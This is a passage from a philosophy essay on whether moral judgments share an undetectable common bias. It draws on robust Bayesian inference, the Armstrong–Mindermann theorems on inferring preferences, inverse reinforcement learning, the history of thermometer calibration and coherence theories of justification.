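Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, call the part of a prior that data cannot change "unrevisable". They recommend using a class of priors and reporting the range of answers. If we assume only that the shared bias is at most 1 in either direction, an average judgment of 2 means the truth is between 1 and 3, and we have no reason to favour the middle.

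Using a set of priors is more honest than giving a single estimate, but it has to be done carefully. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, considers an official deciding whether to adopt a policy. A study will show that the policy's effect is either 2 or −2, with equal probability, and the effect on the official's own population may differ from the study's result by up to 1. All of the official's priors give an expected effect of zero on this population. Suppose the official waits for the result and then assumes the worst effect consistent with it. The assumed effect will be 1 if the study shows 2, and −3 if it shows −2. The average is −1, which is worse than the expected effect under any of the original priors. Lim proves that only certain classes of priors avoid this problem, including the class that allows every possibility within the bounds.

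The bounds on a shared moral bias still need a basis. If nobody can say how large the bias might be, the range of possible answers covers the whole scale.

### Beckstead's case against counterexamples

Beckstead advises us to rely more on priors when we expect more error, as two extreme cases illustrate. If God were telling us the answers, we could reject any theory that didn't fit them exactly. If our measuring device displayed "6" regardless of the facts, we would have only our priors. In the normal model, raising the expected size of the bias likewise moves the estimate from 1.6 to 0.4, closer to our initial guess of zero.

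This matters because philosophers often test moral theories with counterexamples. Utilitarianism, for instance, implies that enough headaches are worse than one death, which many people find absurd. Beckstead says he has seen philosophers reject the utilitarian account of value mainly for this reason. He compares them to someone who rejects a simple curve because it misses a few points, even though it fits most of the data.

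A critic could reply that we can easily invent many variations on the headaches case, so the theory fails to fit a whole range of the data. Beckstead answers that our intuitions about similar cases probably share the same errors, in which case further variations add almost no evidence.

How much our intuitions count against a theory depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a theory and its rival start out equally likely and disagree about five cases. Our intuitions favour the rival in all five, and intuitions of this kind are right 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the theory's probability falls to 12 percent. If the intuitions are all right or all wrong together, it falls only to 40 percent, the same as after one case.

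Beckstead advises philosophers to look for several *kinds* of counterexample, though he allows that a single one can be enough to reject a theory. For example, average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average well-being. Suppose some people are suffering terribly, and we add many more who suffer slightly less. The average rises, so this counts as an improvement under the theory. Beckstead thinks this is very strong evidence against the theory, because people are confident that adding miserable lives is bad, and because anyone drawn to the theory was probably thinking only of people whose lives were good.

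### Priors are human too

Beckstead's priors include background knowledge, general standards of reasoning, and what he calls "basic hunches" about which moral theories are true. These hunches come from the same human minds as the intuitions they are supposed to correct. Beckstead says judgments about general principles, like judgments about cases, are less reliable than most people believe.

In the normal model, our prior for the truth has the same effect as one extra opinion that the answer is 0, with a typical error of 1. The model assumes that this error is unrelated to the shared bias in everyone's judgments. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is still 1.0, but its standard deviation rises from 0.71 to 0.87. Because the prior (0) and the judgments (2) disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but we cannot tell from the disagreement whether both are also too low by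 some shared amount.

This objection adds a condition to Beckstead's advice but does not refute it. Relying more on priors helps if they are less biased than the intuitions, or at least biased in different ways. Some priors may meet this condition. For example, the hunch that distance cannot matter in itself may be free of an error caused by how vividly we picture a nearby child. But people who think only about abstract principles may overlook something they would notice in a concrete case. To decide which to trust, we need evidence about how people form each kind of judgment ("Learning where moral judgments come from") or some other check on its accuracy.

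### Simplicity and the two worlds

Some priors don't come from moral intuitions. Many scientists prefer simple hypotheses to complicated ones, a preference known as Occam's razor, which seems unrelated to how people feel about children in danger. Beckstead suggests that people who already value simplicity should give it more weight once they learn how biased their intuitions are. They might move away from theories with many separate duties and towards rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. He does not insist that simplicity is a good guide in ethics, and he notes that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt it.

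But simplicity does not decide between the two worlds that fit Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's scores, because both descriptions have to include distance. It belongs in the moral theory if distance matters, and in the description of people's bias if it doesn't. Someone who counts only the simplicity of the moral theory will choose the world where distance doesn't matter, but they need a reason to ignore the complexity of the bias.

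### The Armstrong–Mindermann theorems

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result about the related problem of whether an AI system could work out what people want by watching what they do, given that people often act irrationally.

They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The *policy* is what the person does in every possible situation. The *reward function* gives each action in each situation a score, which represents how much the person wants it. The *planner* turns the reward function into the policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases:

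planner(reward function) = policy

An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to work out the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. They prove this with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. For example, someone who eats porridge every morning may love it, or may hate it and be very bad at choosing what to eat.

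One might hope that Occam's razor would eliminate such silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument against the razor has three steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the policy. So no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself.
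2. A programmer who has the policy can build several absurd pairs from it with a few extra instructions. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.
3. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives another pair that fits, just as multiplying two numbers by −1 leaves their product unchanged. This also takes only a few instructions, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

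To apply this to ethics, let the reward function stand for moral truth, the policy for all human moral judgments, and the planner for the way truth becomes judgment. The absurd pairs and the reversed pair then have moral counterparts:

| Planner and reward function | What it means for preferences | Moral counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The planner ignores the rewards, which are all zero | People want nothing and act anyway | Nothing is right or wrong, and people judge as they do anyway |
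| The planner picks the highest reward, which always goes to what people do | People want exactly what they do | Every human judgment is correct |
| The planner picks the lowest reward, which always goes to what people do | People always do what they want least | Every human judgment is the opposite of the truth |
| The intended pair, with both parts reversed | People want the opposite of what they seem to want and pursue it backwards | The correct moral theory is upside down, and so is our moral sense |

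Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include much detail about human irrationality. For example, it would have to specify why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They offer this argument as a conjecture, without proof. If it is correct, Occam's razor favours the absurd pairs.

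Considering only the complexity of the reward function does not help, because the simplest reward function assigns zero to everything. Similarly, the simplest moral theory is that nothing is wrong.

The paper includes the caveat that its results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The length of a program depends on the language, and someone could design one in which the intended pair is a single symbol and all the others are enormously long. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This weakens the theorems, but simplicity still cannot identify the intended pair, because we would already have to know that pair to design a language that makes it short.

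### Where preferences and moral truth differ

The translation into ethics is imperfect. A person's preferences are facts about that person, so we may be able to learn them by studying how the person thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who matches her opponent's bet. She may want to win and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think his hand is better. Her action fits both explanations, but we could tell which was right if we could read her reasoning and knew what its symbols meant. If moral truth is independent of human judgment, we could learn from people's reasoning how they reached a verdict, but not whether it was correct.

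The second row of the table is also less absurd in ethics. Nobody believes that people always do exactly what they want, but many people believe that the moral judgments all humans share are correct. So the theorems are compatible with common sense being more credible than the upside-down theory, but they show that simplicity is not the reason.

Finally, unlike an action, which is not an attempt to state a preference, a moral judgment is an attempt to state the truth. It is therefore natural to assume that judgments roughly follow the truth, which rules out the upside-down theory. This assumption is reasonable and almost everyone makes it, but it is about the planner and does not come from the judgments.

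Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions". They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and that these judgements often agree. Since behaviour alone cannot support these judgements, people must share assumptions that they did not learn by observation. In ethics, those assumptions could contain an undetected shared bias.

### Biases of a known form

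We can do much better if we know what kind of mistake people make. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a program that jointly infers the preferences and biases of imaginary people who walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. These people may have false beliefs about which places are open, and they may give in to temptation. The program assumes a formula for temptation, in which a reward at a delay of d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and infers k, the strength of the effect.

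In one test, a person ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A program that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, because the doughnut shop was on the way to the café and the person had once taken a longer route that avoided it. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent also thought the person preferred the café. People were almost evenly split, and the comparison measures whether the program agreed with them, not whether it was correct. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human opinion is a priority for future work.

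A similar formula could describe a moral bias. Suppose the true wrongness of letting a child die is 85 at any distance, but people's average score is 85/(1 + k × distance). If the distant child is one unit away, the average score of 40 implies that k is about 1.1. The formula then predicts an average score of about 26 for a child twice as far away, which a survey could test.

If the survey found 26, it would support the formula as a description of human judgment. But someone who thought that wrongness itself declines with distance could use the same formula to predict 26, so the survey could not show whether the curve describes a bias or the truth. In Evans and colleagues' program, the programmers settled that question by classifying the formula as temptation rather than part of what people want.

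*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews results showing that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to wrong conclusions about what people want. In some settings, a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the conclusions.

Even when we know a person's planner completely, their behaviour leaves part of their reward function open, according to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). We can add a bonus for arriving in a situation and take it back when the person leaves, without changing any of their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a remedy for cases where we know the planner. Watching the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences fixes the rewards up to a constant. When the planner is unknown, as in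 Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, watching people in more environments need not help.

Schwarzer and colleagues take a different approach, which assumes nothing about the form of the bias. They train a program to infer rewards from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards it was meant to achieve. In simulated robot tasks, the program inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. It could learn to interpret someone who always did the opposite of what they wanted, as long as they behaved the same way in new cases as in the training examples.

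The moral equivalent would be a collection of moral questions with known answers, paired with people's judgments about them. A program could then learn how human judgment departs from the truth and correct for it on other questions. But if humans supplied the answers, and all humans shared a bias, the program would learn to reproduce that bias.

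## Checking moral judgment against an independent source

In many fields, people can easily check an instrument against right answers that don't come from it. For example, they can find out that a bathroom scale reads two kilos too heavy by putting a ten-kilo weight on it. Does ethics have a similar independent check?

### What an external anchor has to do

An *external anchor* is a source of answers to some moral questions whose errors are not the errors of the judgments under test. It does not have to be perfect. Let Mⱼ be the average human judgment about case j, which equals Tⱼ + Sⱼ, the truth plus the shared bias. Let the second source give the answer Cⱼ = Tⱼ + Eⱼ, where Eⱼ is its own error. Subtracting one from the other gives

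Mⱼ − Cⱼ = Sⱼ − Eⱼ

Subtracting people's score from the second source's score cancels the truth and leaves the difference between their errors. If the second source has no error, this difference is the shared bias. If its errors are random, they average out over repeated checks. If it has the same error as people, the difference is zero and the check detects no bias. If it shares only part of their error, the check misses that part. Suppose the true score for the distant child is 85 and people give 40. A source that is 30 points too lenient gives 55, so the comparison reveals only 15 of the 45 points of bias.

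Anyone who uses an anchor therefore relies on two premises: that the source's errors are unrelated to ours, and that its answers are about moral truth rather than something else that is easier to measure. I will call the second the *bridging premise*. If people accept either premise only because it agrees with their moral judgments, a shared bias can still affect the result.

Suppose an infallible source tells Ana, Ben and Chloe that letting the nearby child die has a wrongness of exactly 85. Their average score is 85, so they have no shared bias on that case. But they have learned nothing about the distant child, because letting the nearby child die would score 85 whether or not distance matters.

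To go further, they have to assume that the bias carries over from one case to the other. With that assumption, they will conclude that the distant child's true score is 40. If distance is what biases them, they will be wrong by 45 points and more confident than before.

They also have to assume how the bias carries over to other cases. Suppose the source had given 70 for the nearby child, which would make people 15 points too harsh. The true figure for the distant child would then be 25 if people are too harsh by the same number of points everywhere, or about 33 if they exaggerate by the same proportion.

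A direct answer about the distant child would settle the matter. Knowing only that distance makes no moral difference would still help a lot. We would then know that the two biases differ by 45 points, but not whether both acts deserve a score of 40, 85 or something else.

### Cummins's telescope

The philosopher Robert Cummins argued that no anchor of this kind could do philosophers any good. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, starts from the usual method of ethics, in which people adjust general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. He thinks that this method gets its authority from its resemblance to science, where researchers adjust theories and observations to each other in the same way. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, reconstructs what follows:

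1. Observations are evidence in science because scientists can calibrate the instruments and senses that produce them. Galileo's opponents asked whether the telescope itself had produced the mountains he saw on the moon. The proper response was to point it at things of known size, shape, distance and colour.
2. To calibrate intuition, philosophers would need an answer key. The key has to cover the right subject. It can't come from intuition, or from any other source that needs calibrating, such as the intuitions of experts. It also can't consist of cases on which everyone already agrees, because there is no point in giving a test that everyone will pass.
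3. Only a fully worked-out theory of the subject could supply such a key. People would have to accept the theory for its own virtues, such as elegance and simplicity.
4. Anyone who had that theory could use it to answer every question in the subject.
5. So intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

The ban on agreed cases is especially important for shared bias. Almost everyone condemns letting the nearby child die, so it is tempting to put that case in the answer key.

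Step 3 may be too generous. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems suggest that simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible moral theory from one that reverses its judgments, so a theory's elegance may not establish that it is correct. Step 4 is weak because it treats the key as all or nothing. If the key covered a tenth of moral questions, intuition could still be useful for the rest, provided what we learned from the tenth carried over.

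### Would eyesight pass the test?

Irikefe objects that Cummins holds intuition to a higher standard than the telescope. People tested telescopes on objects whose size and shape they knew from eyesight, which also needs calibrating.

Even eyesight would fail a standard that requires every source of knowledge to be checked against an independent one. An eye doctor tests a patient with a chart of letters, but relies on their own eyes to tell whether the patient reads it correctly. Anyone who tested the doctor's eyes also relied on their own, so the chain of tests ends with eyes that nobody has tested. Since eyesight is obviously a source of knowledge, Irikefe concludes that the standard is wrong.

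The philosopher Brian Weatherson had pointed out that we can check sight against touch, but it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that we could check against each other. Irikefe answers that nobody has certified touch as reliable either, so checking sight against it is like checking one uncalibrated thermometer against another.

Irikefe is right that nobody can meet the demand for a certified source, because each certificate would need another. But an uncertified source can still expose a shared error, as long as it does not depend on the faculty being tested. For example, a straight stick half under water looks bent to everyone but feels straight. Touch can reveal the error because the bending of light does not affect it.

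The eye test is a poor model for detecting a bias that all humans share. It checks whether a patient's vision falls within the normal human range, so it finds short sight, which only some people have, but would miss an illusion that affects everyone, such as the moon looking larger near the horizon.

### Extrapolating from the easy cases

In 2012, Jonathan Weinberg and four colleagues proposed a less demanding method, which they called *extrapolative calibration*. It requires a set of cases, covering only part of the subject, on which we already know that the instrument is right. It also requires a theory of how the instrument works that gives us a reason to expect it to be right elsewhere.

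Galileo's telescope fits this description better than it fits Cummins's. Irikefe cites the philosopher Edouard Machery, who notes that people could test the telescope on towers but not on the craters of the moon, and that opponents such as Martin Horky exploited this limitation. Galileo's supporters needed a reason to think that the lenses affected light from both in the same way before they could generalize from towers to craters.

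Weinberg and colleagues doubted that philosophers could use the method yet. They thought everyday intuitions lacked a theory that would extend their reliability to philosophical cases. Expert, reflective and especially forceful intuitions had candidate theories, they thought, but did not form a suitable set of certified cases.

Irikefe believes the missing theory exists. According to this theory, people judge philosophical cases with the same abilities they use every day. To support it, he cites a 2015 study by Guy Kahane and colleagues, in which people who thought it less wrong to push a stranger to his death to save several others also tended to be more lenient about dishonest business conduct, with a correlation of 0.31.

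Irikefe vouches only for judgments about cases that could easily happen, which excludes stories about rays from outer space that damage someone's brain. He also relies on experiments to settle whether the judgment in each case can be trusted. In one of his examples, researchers told people in 23 countries a story about someone whose belief is true only by luck. Between about 70 and 90 percent said the person did not really know it. In another, experimenters could not consistently reproduce an earlier finding that people's verdicts on a thought experiment depended on which story they had read just before.

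This method cannot detect an error that is present in every case it extrapolates from. For each everyday case, it takes the human judgment Mⱼ as the truth, so its estimate of the bias is Mⱼ − Mⱼ, which is zero whatever the real bias is. The method then uses the theory of the instrument to extend that estimate to all the other cases. Better evidence for the theory makes the problem worse, because if one ability handles both everyday and philosophical cases, a fault in that ability affects both.

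The experiments don't help with this, because they look only for differences between cultures or between orders of presentation.

Even if the everyday judgments are all correct, the theory of the instrument may be circular. Suppose people are right about the nearby child. To conclude that their judgment is also reliable for the distant child, we must assume that distance does not distort moral judgment, which is what we wanted to find out. Irikefe suggests that evolution adapted our abilities to events that can easily happen, because such events mattered for survival. This is plausible for judgments of fact, since people who misjudge a flood may drown. The section "Learning where moral judgments come from" discusses whether evolution would also favour true moral judgments.

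Extrapolative calibration is sound when the certified cases come from a source independent of the judgment being tested. In ethics, all five candidates that Weinberg and colleagues considered for this role were kinds of human intuition.

### Nobody can pick out the moral experts

Most people who trust a weather forecaster have never studied meteorology. They trust the forecaster's record, which they can check against the weather. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that ethics has no similar "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", that shows who is getting moral questions right (quoted in Sherman 2014, *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*).

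McGrath allows that some people may be much better at moral questions than others, but argues that we can't tell who they are. Long study doesn't identify them, because philosophers who have examined the issues thoroughly still disagree. A reputation for wisdom doesn't either, because different traditions admire people who would give different answers.

*Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (McGrath, 2011) presents doubts about moral expertise as a problem for the view that moral truth is independent of what anyone believes. On that view, there is something for experts to be right about, so it is strange that nobody can identify the experts. The model of shared bias offers one explanation, since people's judgments alone do not show who judges best.

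Sherman replies that we can sometimes find reasons to distrust a judge without such a check. McGrath came to accept an example from the philosopher Nathan King, in which abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgment. No independent check shows that financial interests make *moral* views less accurate. But financial interests distort other kinds of views, and Sherman thinks this is strong evidence that they distort moral ones too.

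Loyalty can also distort judgment, and Irikefe describes a case where anyone could check the answer. Researchers showed almost 700 American adults photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Fifteen percent of Trump voters chose the half-empty picture of Trump's crowd, compared with 3 percent of people who had not voted.

This kind of argument is the most promising version of extrapolative calibration, and its certified cases really do come from outside ethics. It works best for biases that some people lack, as the non-voters in the survey did. To use it on a bias that all humans share, we would have to show that everyone makes a similar mistake about facts. If people everywhere underestimated deaths in distant disasters, and official counts proved it, we would have reason to suspect their moral judgments about distance too.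 But this would not show how large the moral error was, or even that there was one, because distance could matter morally even though it doesn't affect a death toll.

### Thermometers without known temperatures

Scientists built reliable temperature scales without a list of true temperatures to start from, which seems to show that nobody needs an independent source to check against. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes this history in a 2004 book, which NYU's lecture slides *Inventing Temperature* summarise.

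Early thermometer makers marked 0 where the liquid stood in freezing water and 100 where it stood in boiling water, then divided the space between them evenly. Thermometers with different liquids disagreed in the middle, so that when mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water read 26. To find out which was right, the makers had to know how each liquid expands as it gets hotter, but to measure that they already needed a correct thermometer. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means "involving a law of nature"). Checking moral judgment poses a similar problem, since a thermometer's reading depends on both the true temperature and the instrument's distortion, much as a moral judgment may depend on both moral truth and a shared human bias.

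In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to create known temperatures by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, for example, should end up halfway between the two. On his scale, which ran from 0 to 80, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 at a calculated temperature of 40, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. By this test, mercury was clearly the best. But De Luc's calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected this and argued that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought. René-Just Haüy, who had a different theory of heat, argued that they were colder. The mixtures gave De Luc an independent check on his thermometers, but nobody could test the assumption behind it without a thermometer they already trusted.

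In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tried something more modest. If a type of thermometer shows true temperatures, he reasoned, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. He compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
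| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the highest temperature, the two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. But when Regnault filled air thermometers with air at different densities, their readings stayed within about 0.3 degrees of one another up to about 340°C.

Regnault's test needs no theory of heat. It assumes only that an object has one temperature at a time, so two thermometers that disagree cannot both be right. The test ruled out mercury as a general standard for high temperatures, but it did not prove that air thermometers were right. According to NYU's slides, Regnault never established that air expands evenly as it warms. If every air thermometer showed 45 when the true temperature was 50, they would all agree and pass the test.

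Regnault also could not count on his test to single out one type of thermometer. Two types might each have been consistent but disagreed with each other, or every type might have failed.

In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo explains that physicists came to trust their thermometers without ever having a final proof. They used rough standards to build better ones, then used the better ones to correct the originals, a process that Chang calls "epistemic iteration". Physicists had several advantages that moral philosophers may lack.

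Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with three kinds of instrument that worked in unrelated ways: an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which produces a voltage where two metals meet. The results converged on about −40°C. If the alcohol expanded unevenly, that would not make the thermocouple err by the same amount.

None of the instruments needed to be trustworthy at the start. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. Chang writes that the standards Wedgwood's critics preferred were as poorly established as his own, and that the main strength of those standards was that they agreed with each other.

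The moral judgments of different people are more like air thermometers filled at different densities. People differ in many ways, but they are instruments of the same type. (Minds with a different origin would be more like a thermocouple, as "Convergence under argument" discusses, and "Coherence among moral judgments" asks how much agreement proves in general.)

Different instruments can agree and still mislead. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, explains that scientists who calibrate a new instrument against an old one have to assume that both measure the same quantity. The risk of being misled grows when the new instrument measures beyond the old one's range, because an error may appear only there. For moral judgment, cases far from familiar ones could be such a range.

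Jalloh argues that physics has an outside check on the assumption that two instruments measure the same thing. The two sides of a physical equation must have the same dimensions, so a mass can equal another mass but never a force. Physicists can apply this rule without relying on their explanation of how an instrument works. The rule can show that two instruments measure different things, but it can't prove that they measure the same thing. No one has found a comparable rule for wrongness, which has no agreed units.

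Temperature also has effects that people can use. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute temperature scale from the theory of heat engines, and experiments connected that scale to gas thermometers. An engineer who gets temperatures badly wrong will build engines that perform worse than expected.

In *Should Moral Intuitionism Go Social?*, Backes, Eklund and Michaelson respond to three philosophers who defend moral intuition partly by its practical achievements, such as loving relationships and trust. Backes and colleagues accept that precise control over the environment gives us some reason to believe a scientific theory, but they argue that the achievements credited to moral intuition may have nothing to do with its accuracy. A society that undervalued distant children could be just as loving and trusting at home as one that valued them correctly.

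Thermometry shows that Cummins is wrong to demand a set of answers already known to be correct, but it gives no example of people comparing their instruments with one another and discovering an error common to all of them.

### Is the goodness of pleasure an anchor?

Some philosophers think we have one piece of moral knowledge that does not depend on moral intuition. On this view, anyone who burns a hand can tell that pain is bad just by attending to it.

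In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu reaches this view through scepticism. He argues that people disagree so widely about morality that many of their moral beliefs must be false. The ordinary ways of forming moral beliefs are therefore unreliable, and we should give up any belief that rests on them. This includes beliefs that everyone shares, because an unreliable process that operates everywhere could lead everyone to the same mistake. For example, parents' influence on what children learn about morality may explain why all cultures agree that people should provide for their elderly parents.

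Sinhababu thinks that one belief survives, the belief that pleasure is good, because it comes from *phenomenal introspection*, or looking inward to see what an experience is like. His conclusion is a form of hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself.

In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu says we can trust introspection about goodness because introspection gives us true nonmoral beliefs, such as the belief that experiences of sound have volume. This argument again extrapolates from easy cases. It relies on the assumption that a process that correctly reports what an experience is like also correctly reports whether the experience is good.

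Joe Carlsmith rejects this premise. He argues that pleasure is part of the natural world, so even a very direct view of it shows us only more of the natural world. How pleasure feels and whether it has value are separate facts. Someone could claim that introspection reveals both, but this would be a new power, and introspection's success in judging the volume of sounds does not support it. Carlsmith agrees that our conviction that pain is bad is unusually strong, but he asks where it comes from.

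The premise that pleasure is good could easily reflect a shared bias. Creatures whose feelings steer them towards food and away from fire would probably be just as convinced that pleasure is good even if it had no value. A hedonist could avoid this problem by defining "good" as the way pleasure feels. Introspection would then be reliable about goodness, but the hedonist would need another premise to show that anyone ought to promote that feeling.

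Even if we accept the anchor, it doesn't settle the case of the distant child. Sinhababu says hedonism leads to utilitarianism only when we combine it with principles about adding up pleasures and judging acts by their consequences. Ana can learn from introspection that her own pain is bad, but not whether a distant child's pain should count as much in her decisions as a nearby child's, and the 45-point gap concerns that comparison.

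### Can scientists measure right and wrong?

Moral naturalists believe that moral properties are part of the natural world, so people can investigate them much as they investigate heat. Two well-known versions date from the 1980s. Richard Boyd identified goodness with a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship and cooperation. Peter Railton tied moral rightness to what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally, and suggested that societies tend to suffer unrest when they neglect some group's interests.

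If a view like this is correct, wrongness has effects that scientists can measure, and those measurements could expose some moral errors that everyone makes. Suppose every society approved of a certain way of feeding babies, and doctors found that it stunted their growth. Their measurements would show that everyone had misjudged the practice. This is most convincing when the moral error comes from a factual one, as it does here, because people already believed that stunting babies' growth is bad.

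The bridging premise is that wrongness is identical to a particular natural property. For the two children, here are two candidates:

| Wrongness is identical to | What measurement would show |
|---|---|
| The harm the child suffers without help | The two acts are equally wrong |
| That harm, reduced by the child's distance | Letting the nearby child die is worse |

Scientists could measure both properties with medical records and a map, but the measurements would not show which one is wrongness. If researchers chose the property that best matches people's moral judgments, they would choose the second, and any shared bias about distance would become part of their definition of wrongness.

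Carlsmith explains what naturalists need instead. They have to work out how a concept such as goodness picks out something in the natural world, and then find out what that thing is. Boyd's proposal was, roughly, that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates how people use it over time. "Water" referred to H₂O in this way long before anyone knew any chemistry. But if distance makes people everywhere more lenient, then distance is part of what regulates their use of "wrong", and the proposal seems to favour the second property again. (A naturalist could accept this and deny that people are biased at all, which comes close to the views in "Defining moral truth by human judgment".)

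Chemists could correct the popular use of "water" because its hidden structure explained how samples behaved. To correct moral judgment in the same way, naturalists would need to show that undiscounted harm explains something that harm discounted for distance does not. The social unrest Railton cites is the right sort of evidence, but it may be missing where we need it most, because a distant child whom nobody helps is unlikely to cause unrest in the society that failed to help.

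Measuring well-being raises the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova observed that researchers who design well-being questionnaires often avoid theorising about what well-being is and rely on what their respondents believe about it. If all humans were wrong about what makes a life go well, a questionnaire designed this way would contain the same error, and its results would seem to confirm the mistaken belief.

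## Coherence among moral judgments

We can check moral judgments against one another even when we have no outside source to check them against. Many philosophers think judgments are more likely to be true when they fit together well, just as a detective trusts a story more when several clues support it.

### Coherence and consistency

A set of claims is *consistent* if all of them could be true at once. That is a weak requirement. "Lying is wrong" and "penguins can't fly" are consistent, but neither is a reason to believe the other.

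The claims in a *coherent* set also support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of John, who was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. Any two of these claims make the third more likely, though they don't logically imply it. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis defined a set as coherent if each claim becomes more probable when we assume the rest.

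Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gives a counterexample to Lewis's test of coherence. In a certain town, all and only the students like to party, all and only the people in their eighties watch birds, and very few people in their eighties are students. Someone describes a murder suspect as a student who likes to party and a bird-watcher in their eighties. The description passes Lewis's test because each part becomes more probable given the rest, even though a bird-watcher in their eighties is very unlikely to be a student who likes to party. Philosophers have proposed many other definitions of coherence but have not agreed on one.

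By most definitions, Ana's judgments about the two children are coherent if she also believes that duties weaken with distance. That principle explains why she scores the two cases differently, and her scores support it.

But a well-written novel is coherent too. A rival set of beliefs, in which distance doesn't matter but a bias makes people think it does, also fits together as well as Ana's. So anyone who treats coherence as a sign of truth needs to say something about where the judgments came from.

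### Witnesses who agree

Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. We might not believe any of them alone, but they would be very unlikely to all invent the same story, so their agreement is strong evidence that it is true.

Lewis thought that agreement between witnesses supports their claims only if each witness has at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement between independent witnesses is enough, even if each one's word alone gives us no reason to believe it. If he was right, we could have reason to trust moral judgments because they fit together, even though nobody has checked one against the truth.

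Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects for a crime, as in Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), so the probability that Smith did it is 0.1. A witness accuses Smith with probability 0.8 if he is guilty and 0.2 if he is innocent. After one accusation, the probability of guilt is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

The effect of a second accusation depends on how the two are connected:

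| The two witnesses | Both accuse Smith if he is guilty | Both accuse him if he is innocent | Probability of guilt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge independently | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| The second repeats the first half the time | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| The second always repeats the first | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Judge independently, but accuse Smith half the time whether or not he did it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

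If the two witnesses judge independently, they are 16 times as likely to both accuse Smith if Smith is guilty as if Smith is innocent. If one copies the other, that ratio falls to 4, the same as for a single accusation, so the second accusation adds no evidence.

Witnesses who have never met can also fail to be independent if, like jurors at a trial, they all rely on the same evidence.

### Agreement cannot create credibility

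In 1997, Michael Huemer proved that the result in the last row of the table holds generally. If a witness's report on its own does not change the probability of a claim, the witness must make that report with the same probability, k, whether the claim is true or false. Two independent witnesses of this kind both make the report with probability k² whether the claim is true or false, so their agreement does not change the claim's probability either. If a thousand such witnesses agreed, the probability of Smith's guilt would still be 0.1.

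Olsson extended the theorem to reports about different things, such as one witness's report that Robert has a gun and another's that he is a professional criminal. This matters for ethics because people hope that judgments about many different cases will support one another.

One might answer that agreement is evidence about the witnesses themselves, since two people who name the same suspect probably weren't guessing. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, describes a model of Olsson's that allows for this. The witnesses are either both perfectly reliable or both guessing at random, and we don't know which. Suppose there are ten suspects, including Forbes, and a 10 percent chance that the witnesses are reliable. When one witness names Forbes, the probability that he is guilty rises from 0.10 to 0.19. When the other names him too, it rises to 0.57, and the probability that the witnesses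 are reliable rises from 0.10 to 0.53.

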